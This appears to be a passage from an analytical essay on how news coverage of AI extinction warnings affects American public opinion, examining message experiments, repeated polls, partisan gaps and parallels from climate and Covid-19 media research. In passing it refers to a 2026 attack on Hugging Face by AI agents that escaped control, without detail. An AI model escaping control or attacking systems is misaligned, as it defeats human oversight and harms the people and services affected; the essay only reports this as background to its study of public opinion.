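The researchers go too far when they conclude that extinction is "not an effective theme" for engaging the public. A message can rank last of six and still persuade people, and the study had no control group to test whether it did. Three messages are also a small sample of a theme, and one odd sentence about AI as a therapist was enough to pull down the average for mental health.

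Trippenbach and colleagues want to mobilise the public, so they have a practical interest in knowing which messages work. They attribute the poor result for extinction messages to people's reluctance to think about death, poor grasp of exponential growth and lack of personal experience of such a danger. Their survey did not test these explanations. It also took place nine months before the attack on Hugging Face, which gave people a concrete example of AI escaping control.

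Climate research shows the gap between alarm and action more clearly, because some experiments measured what people did. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, tested 11 short interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Presenting frightening information about the effects of climate change increased people's willingness to share climate information on social media by about 12%, more than any other intervention. But participants could also have real trees planted by working through tedious pages of numbers, and none of the interventions made them do more of this, while several made them do less.

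The tree task took more time and patience than sharing a post. The result may help explain how Jacob Coxon's resignation drew more than 100 million views on X, and it is a reason not to treat those views as a sign that people were ready to act.

Threatening messages about Covid-19 had a similarly limited effect. Dorison, Lerner and colleagues (2022) studied 15,929 people in 84 countries for *In COVID-19 Health Messaging, Loss Framing Increases Anxiety with Little-to-No Concomitant Benefits*. Some participants read that they could endanger themselves and other people if they did not take precautions, while others read that they could protect themselves and other people if they did. The threatening version made people more anxious but had little or no effect on what they intended to do, which policies they supported or whether they looked for more information.

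The two Covid-19 messages recommended the same precautions and differed only in emphasis, at a time when almost everyone already knew about the virus. A first warning about an unfamiliar danger could change behaviour more, because people would learn something new from it. Kelsey Piper gave such a warning in February 2020, when she advised people to buy food and supplies.

### How to read a small effect

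An average change can hide larger changes in both directions. In AI Impacts' main poll, the arguments raised estimates of the risk by an average of about 1.3 percentage points, but 65% of people didn't change their answer, 20% raised it and 15% lowered it. The average change would be 1.3 points if, for example, the increases averaged 14 points and the decreases averaged 10.

Outside an experiment, a headline's effect also depends on how many people see it. Five headlines about extinction raised ratings by about 0.25 points on a five-point scale among people paid to read them. If a tenth of the public saw the same headlines and reacted the same way, the national average would rise by 0.025 points, too little for an ordinary poll to detect.

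Such effects often fade. In 2006 a team led by the political scientist Alan Gerber randomised when and where television advertisements for the governor of Texas, Rick Perry, were broadcast. The advertisements increased his support considerably, but most of the effect disappeared within about a week. News of a lasting danger might affect people for longer than an advertisement does. However, Hoes and Gilardi, Bingaman's team and Hou's team all measured opinions immediately after participants finished reading, so their results can't show how quickly the effects of AI news fade.

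Repetition could compensate for fading. Suppose people read five extinction headlines every week, each batch adds 0.25 points, and half of the accumulated effect disappears before the next batch. The total would level off at 0.5 points, twice the effect of one batch. If nine-tenths disappeared each week, it would level off at about 0.28 points. If nothing disappeared, the total would reach 2 points after eight weeks, half the width of the scale. That is hard to believe, because people who are already worried have less room to move up the scale and most people would get used to the message.

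Opposing messages also limit how large an effect can grow. In Bingaman and colleagues' experiment, people who read about both dangers and benefits responded much like those who had read about neither. Americans heard opposing messages in September 2026, when the president called Coxon's warning a hoax within a week.

Experiments can underestimate the effect of news that people have already seen. When Hoes and Gilardi began theirs in February 2024, many people in the control group had probably seen extinction warnings in the news the year before, so the experiment measured what five more headlines added. If the first warnings in 2023 had changed people's views the most, that effect would already have been present in every group, and comparing the groups could not have revealed it.

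## Polls, and natural experiments on news exposure

In spring 2026, Americans were about as worried that AI would end humanity as they had been three years earlier. The polling company YouGov has asked them several times "how concerned, if at all," they are that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth".

| Interviews | People | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Early April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% |
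| 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% |
| 27 November – 3 December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% |
| 5–7 March 2025 | 1,132 | 37% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 | 43% |
| 31 March – 2 April 2026 | 1,099 | 45% |

YouGov first asked the question soon after the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI training, and YouGov (2023) repeated it that November. MarketingProfs reported the low of 36% a year later. The more recent figures come from YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), YouGov (2025) and YouGov's *AI* (2026). Each of those three polls has a margin of error of about four points, so a change of less than about six points between two of them could plausibly be due to chance. The rise from 37% to 45% is larger than that, but the latest rise, from 43% to 45%, is not.

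The drop in the poll readings after 2023 fits the impression that extinction warnings faded from the news that year. But seven readings could fit many patterns of coverage, so testing this would require a monthly count of stories about extinction warnings.

Pew Research Center (2026) has a longer record on a broader question, whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The share who were more concerned was 37% in 2021, 38% in 2022 and 52% in 2023. The jump in 2023 came as news sites began to publish far more about AI, so it could be an early effect of news coverage, one that later experiments could not have detected. It could equally be an effect of ChatGPT itself, which millions of people tried for the first time that year.

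Pew's figure has since stayed between 50% and 52%. It did not dip in 2024 when YouGov's did, which suggests that people became less worried about extinction without becoming any happier about AI in general.

YouGov selects people from a panel that anyone can join, a weakness that Pew's samples do not have. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) leaves such polls out of its comparison of surveys on AI. As a warning, it cites one that found 20% of Americans under 30 agreeing that the Holocaust was a myth. Pew put the same question to a randomly recruited panel and got 3%.

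A bias that stays the same from poll to poll distorts a trend very little. But young people's answers in YouGov's series look unstable. The share of adults under 30 who were concerned about AI ending humanity was 60% in April 2023, fell to 27% in March 2025, and rose to 43% in April 2026. Pew, by contrast, found that concern about AI rose steadily in this age group. Among people aged 65 and over, YouGov's figure rose from 30% to 35% and then 44%, so the flat total may hide a real increase among older Americans.

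### Why different questions do not make a trend

Several polls in 2026 used different wording to ask about extinction. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported that 27% of registered voters thought extinction was likely. In a mid-September poll for *Politico*, 63% rated the risk that advanced AI would destroy humanity as "moderate" or higher, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% were very or somewhat concerned about that risk.

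| Poll | Interviews | People | What they were asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | 31 March – 2 April | 1,099 adult citizens | How concerned they are that AI will end the human race | 45% |
| Jain | 29 May – 3 June | 3,008 registered voters | How likely extinction from AI is | 27% |
| *Politico* | 13–15 September | 2,064 adults | How great the risk is that AI destroys humanity | 63% |
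| Quinnipiac University Poll | Released 30 September | Adults nationwide | How concerned they are about a threat to human survival | 73% |

The polls asked different questions, which explains much of the apparent sharp drop in fear of extinction in May and its near tripling by the end of September. Quinnipiac asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Someone who thinks AI has a 2% chance of killing everyone could reasonably be very concerned and still tell Jain's pollsters that extinction is unlikely. "Could potentially threaten" is also a much weaker claim than "will cause the end".

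The answer options matter too. In YouGov's April poll, 18% said they were not sure, while about 2% gave no opinion in Quinnipiac's. Excluding these people raises YouGov's figure to 55% and Quinnipiac's to 74%, which narrows the gap between them by about a third.

Quinnipiac also didn't specify in its question how AI would threaten anyone. When the pollsters asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting by themselves. Some of the 73% may therefore have been thinking about terrorists or governments rather than the loss of control that Jacob Coxon described.

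A question's format can change a poll's result even when the pollster and the threat are the same. In April 2023, 53% of Americans told YouGov they were concerned about a pandemic ending humanity. When YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked people that August to pick up to three of the most likely causes of extinction, 26% picked a pandemic. People who were still concerned about a pandemic may have left it out because they thought other threats, such as nuclear war and climate change, were more likely.

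YouGov tested its own question for such effects in 2023. In the first poll, the question followed one that mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity", which could have frightened people. In the second, YouGov moved that earlier question later, let people say that extinction by AI was impossible, and listed AI with eight other threats. Concern was 46% in both polls. AI ranked fifth of the nine threats, behind nuclear weapons, world war, a pandemic and climate change.

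The same poll gives a good reason not to take the level of concern about AI too literally. Only 43% of people were concerned about humanity ending from any cause, fewer than were concerned about AI ending it. These answers are inconsistent, and YouGov thinks naming a cause made people more likely to say they were worried. Repeating the question repeats this error, so a change between two polls can still show that concern has risen or fallen.

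### Before and after 8 September

Coxon posted his warning on 8 September 2026, so only interviews conducted after that date can reflect it. Polls published later may rely on earlier interviews. On 16 September, during the uproar, Pew reported that Democrats had become more worried than Republicans about AI, but it had finished interviewing in June. Roser's comparison appeared in November, but four of its five main surveys had ended by July.

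The *Politico* poll was one of the first with interviews after Coxon's post. About half of respondents thought AI leaders who warned of human extinction believed their own warnings, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, adds that 22% saw little or no risk. His headline overstates the findings, because people who call a risk moderate aren't necessarily terrified. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, reported that most Americans worried about AI models harming people on their own initiative, a worry that can include harms far short of extinction.

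Neither poll has earlier results for the same question, so neither can show that the September news changed anyone's mind. Quinnipiac repeated one question, about whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. According to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026), 55% expected more harm in March 2026, up 11 points in a year. In September, after an attack by escaped agents, a famous resignation and weeks of alarming broadcasts, the figure was almost unchanged at 53%.

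This is the best before-and-after comparison available, and it is evidence against a general surge of hostility to AI. It can't rule out a surge in fear of extinction, because a person can become convinced that a future system might kill everyone and still expect today's chatbots to be useful at work.

Polls from October show that Americans were still uneasy about AI. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reported that 64% held that view in a survey by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC. Among 2,545 people whom Ipsos interviewed between 9 and 13 October for ABC News and *The Washington Post*, 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% "extremely good", according to Roser. These questions were not about extinction, and no poll between October and early December seems to have repeated a question that was, so it is unclear whether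 the fear that Quinnipiac measured in September lasted.

Agenda setting, the idea that heavy coverage makes an issue seem important, is also untested. In Jain's poll, 6% of voters ranked AI among their two most important issues, and 25% thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two. The headline claim that these voters "don't care" is unfair to anyone who put the cost of living and health care first. If agenda setting works, the 6% should have risen by late September, and asking the same question again would have been an easy way to test that.

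### Other reasons for opinion to change

Several things other than news coverage could explain the rise in YouGov's series between March 2025 and April 2026. The attack on Hugging Face happened three months after the last reading, so it can't explain that rise. It could explain later increases, although polls alone can't separate its effect from that of the coverage.

Fear of losing work is a more plausible explanation. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that the share of Americans expecting AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. Gallup (2026) found a smaller increase on a similar question, from 73% to 79%. People who are angry about jobs may give a gloomier answer to any question about AI, including one about extinction.

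The timing fits less well over a longer period. Between August 2024 and June 2025, the share of workers who told YouGov that AI would cut jobs in their own industry fell from 48% to 31%. Concern about extinction rose during the last few months of that period. The share expecting AI to have bad effects on society also rose, from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025. A general worsening of opinion about AI therefore explains the rise in extinction fears better than worry about jobs does, though it doesn't explain why opinion worsened.

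Personal experience of AI could make people view it more or less favorably. In April 2023, 63% of people who often used AI tools were concerned about extinction, compared with 37% of those who never used them. By June 2025, people who used AI at least weekly were nearly twice as likely to expect good effects on society as bad ones. Use is also a poor explanation for the recent rise in concern among liberals, since YouGov (2026) found that only 18% of very liberal Americans used AI regularly, compared with 28% of very conservative ones.

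The remaining rival explanation is party cues, signals from politicians that influence what their supporters or opponents think. Between March 2025 and April 2026, concern about extinction rose by 14 points among Democrats and 13 among Republicans. Party cues usually make the two groups' views diverge, so they probably didn't cause that rise.

### Coverage and climate opinion over time

Climate researchers have enough repeated polls to compare public opinion with news coverage statistically. In *Elite cues, media coverage, and public concern* (2017), Jason Carmichael and Robert Brulle built a quarterly index of how threatened Americans felt by climate change from 2001 to 2013. They tested it against the amount of news coverage, politicians' behaviour, the economy, the weather and the publication of scientific information.

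Such an index can combine differently worded questions without making the mistake described above, because it compares the answers to each question only with earlier answers to the same question. Suppose concern rises from 40% to 44% on one question and from 60% to 66% on another. Both have risen by a tenth, so the index rises by a tenth, and the initial 20-point gap between the questions doesn't affect it. With enough repeated questions, researchers could build such an index for AI.

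Carmichael and Brulle found that public concern tended to rise with media coverage, while extreme weather had little effect on national opinion. But the amount of coverage depended largely on politicians' actions and the state of the economy, so the press was often passing on other people's priorities. That resembles indexing, and it fits what happened in September 2026, when company heads and the president soon dominated the coverage.

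Thirteen years of quarterly data provide only 52 observations, and something the researchers did not measure could have moved both coverage and public concern. If coverage usually rises before concern does, concern is less likely to be driving the coverage, but an outside event that reached newsrooms before the public could still have caused both to rise.

*Party Cues in the News* (2021), by Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula, compared the timing of political messages in American climate coverage with polls of Republicans. Republican scepticism tended to grow after messages from Democratic politicians. These messages were also more common in the news than those from Republican politicians and industry-funded sceptics, the groups that many people hold responsible for the scepticism. Merkley and Stecula argue that many Republicans decided what to think about climate change by noticing that Democrats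 were campaigning on it.

Donald Trump's dismissal of AI risk as a hoax might reassure few Republicans but convince many Democrats that the danger is real.

### Viewers of two Fox News programmes

The clearest evidence that news can change behaviour comes from early 2020. *Misinformation During a Pandemic* (2020), by Leonardo Bursztyn, Aakaash Rao and colleagues, compares the audiences of two evening programmes, *Tucker Carlson Tonight* and *Hannity*. The programmes ran back to back on the same channel and appealed to similar conservative viewers. Carlson warned about the coronavirus from early February, while Sean Hannity played it down for weeks and changed his tone by mid-March.

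The researchers first surveyed just over 1,000 Fox News viewers aged 55 or older. Regular viewers of *Hannity* had started taking precautions several days later than other Fox viewers, and regular viewers of *Tucker Carlson Tonight* several days earlier. These differences alone don't show that the programs changed viewers' behavior, because cautious people might have preferred Carlson from the start.

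To get round the problem, the researchers looked for something that made people watch one programme rather than the other but had nothing to do with their attitude to disease. They used the time of evening at which people usually watch television, in four steps:

1. In each area, they measured how many televisions were on during each programme's hour, counting only sets tuned to channels other than Fox News. This captured local habits and left out the appeal of the two presenters.
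2. They combined those habits with the popularity of Fox News in the area. Where Fox was popular and people tended to watch television later, more of them would see *Hannity* simply because it was on when they sat down.
3. They used this to predict how much more *Hannity* than *Tucker Carlson Tonight* each area would watch.
4. They compared predicted viewing with local Covid-19 cases and deaths, adjusting for other differences between areas.

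Areas pushed towards *Hannity* had more cases and deaths in the early weeks. In the first version of the paper, a typical difference in viewing (one standard deviation) was associated with about a third more cases by mid-March and about a quarter more deaths two weeks later. The gap in cases began to close after Hannity's coverage became more like Carlson's, as we would expect if the coverage had caused it.

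The argument depends on the assumption that local viewing hours affect infections only through the two programmes. If people who watch television late also go out more, for instance, the result could be misleading. The researchers reduced this risk by adjusting for many local characteristics, but no test can eliminate it.

The result shows that trusted presenters can affect people's behaviour within weeks, but it does not show that a newspaper article about AI has a similar effect. Hannity's viewers heard the same message night after night from someone they liked, about a danger they could respond to by staying at home. Someone who hears that AI may kill everyone within ten years can take no equivalent precaution.

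A similar study of September 2026 would need two programmes with similar audiences that treated Coxon's warning differently. It would also need a local measure of opinion, because official statistics don't track fear of AI the way hospital records track Covid-19 cases. YouGov's poll of 20,810 people would provide an average of about 100 respondents in each of America's 210 television markets. That is a small sample for any one market, but researchers could combine markets with similar viewing habits.

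### Is AI risk dividing by party?

The best evidence of a new political division is YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, which compares 2023 with September 2026. Concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals but barely changed among conservatives (45% to 44%). Other polls also found Democrats more worried.

| When | Question | Left | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
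| 2023 | Concerned about AI ending humanity | 42% of liberals | 45% of conservatives | −3 |
| March 2025 | Concerned about AI ending humanity | 38% of Democrats | 35% of Republicans | 3 |
| April 2026 | Concerned about AI ending humanity | 52% of Democrats | 48% of Republicans | 4 |
| June 2026 | More concerned than excited about AI | 56% of Democrats | 49% of Republicans | 7 |
| 13–15 September 2026 | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 70% of Harris voters | 60% of Trump voters | 10 |
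| September 2026 | Concerned about AI ending humanity | 61% of liberals | 44% of conservatives | 17 |
| 18–21 September 2026 | AI's risks are "very serious" | 53% of Democrats | 29% of Republicans | 24 |

The gaps in the last column come from four different questions and three ways of dividing people, so their steady increase isn't good evidence of a widening divide. Liberals and conservatives usually disagree more than Democrats and Republicans do, because both parties include moderates. The final row, from YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), counts only people who answered "very serious" to a question that doesn't mention extinction. The April 2026 gap of four points is too small to distinguish from chance, since the poll included only 362 Democrats and 309 Republicans.

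Two comparisons each use the same question and the same groups at both dates. The gap between ideological groups moved 20 points between 2023 and September 2026, while the gap between parties barely changed between March 2025 and April 2026. Together they suggest that most of the division appeared after April 2026, though some doubt remains because one comparison is by ideology and the other by party. Trump's posts of 14 September fall in that period, but so do the attack on Hugging Face, the petition by AI company employees and months of argument over data centres.

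Some evidence suggests that liberals were more inclined to worry before Trump said anything. When YouGov asked early in 2026 about "a technology" ending the human race, without naming AI, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned. The consultancy Engagious (2026) tested messages citing warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not. If that is typical, a news report seen by both groups could widen the gap between them even if no politician commented on it.

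The YouGov comparison fits Merkley and Stecula's idea that people react against the other party, because liberals' concern changed while conservatives' did not. But Trump's dismissal could also have affected conservatives. If the events of the summer would otherwise have raised their concern by ten points, and his dismissal lowered it by ten, the polls would show no change.

The *Politico* poll allows a rough test, because its interviews began the day before Trump's first "hoax" post and ended the day after. Researchers with the raw data could compare Trump voters interviewed on 13 September with those interviewed on 15 September. If Trump voters made up a third of the sample and the interviews were spread evenly, about 230 of them would have been interviewed each day, and only a difference of at least about nine points would be statistically significant. People who answer a survey on its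 first day may also differ from those who answer later.

Trump and Harris voters still agreed on a good deal. Six in ten Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk, and the 17% of Americans who called the destruction of humanity "almost certain" were split evenly between the two groups. In the same poll, 44% of Trump voters and 58% of Harris voters wanted AI development to pause.

Quinnipiac found that 86% of Americans wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed progress, and 9% did not. If three in ten adults are Republicans, at most 30% of Republicans were opposed, and that would require every opponent to be a Republican. Climate change took decades to divide Americans as deeply as it does now, and AI had not divided them that deeply by autumn 2026.

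Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is well placed to show whether the gap is growing. It asked about 1,300 randomly recruited adults the same core questions in February and March 2026 and again in June and July, with separate results for each party. Both rounds ended before Coxon resigned. A third round would show how Democrats and Republicans had each changed since the summer, but not how much of the change was due to Trump, the news or the agents themselves.
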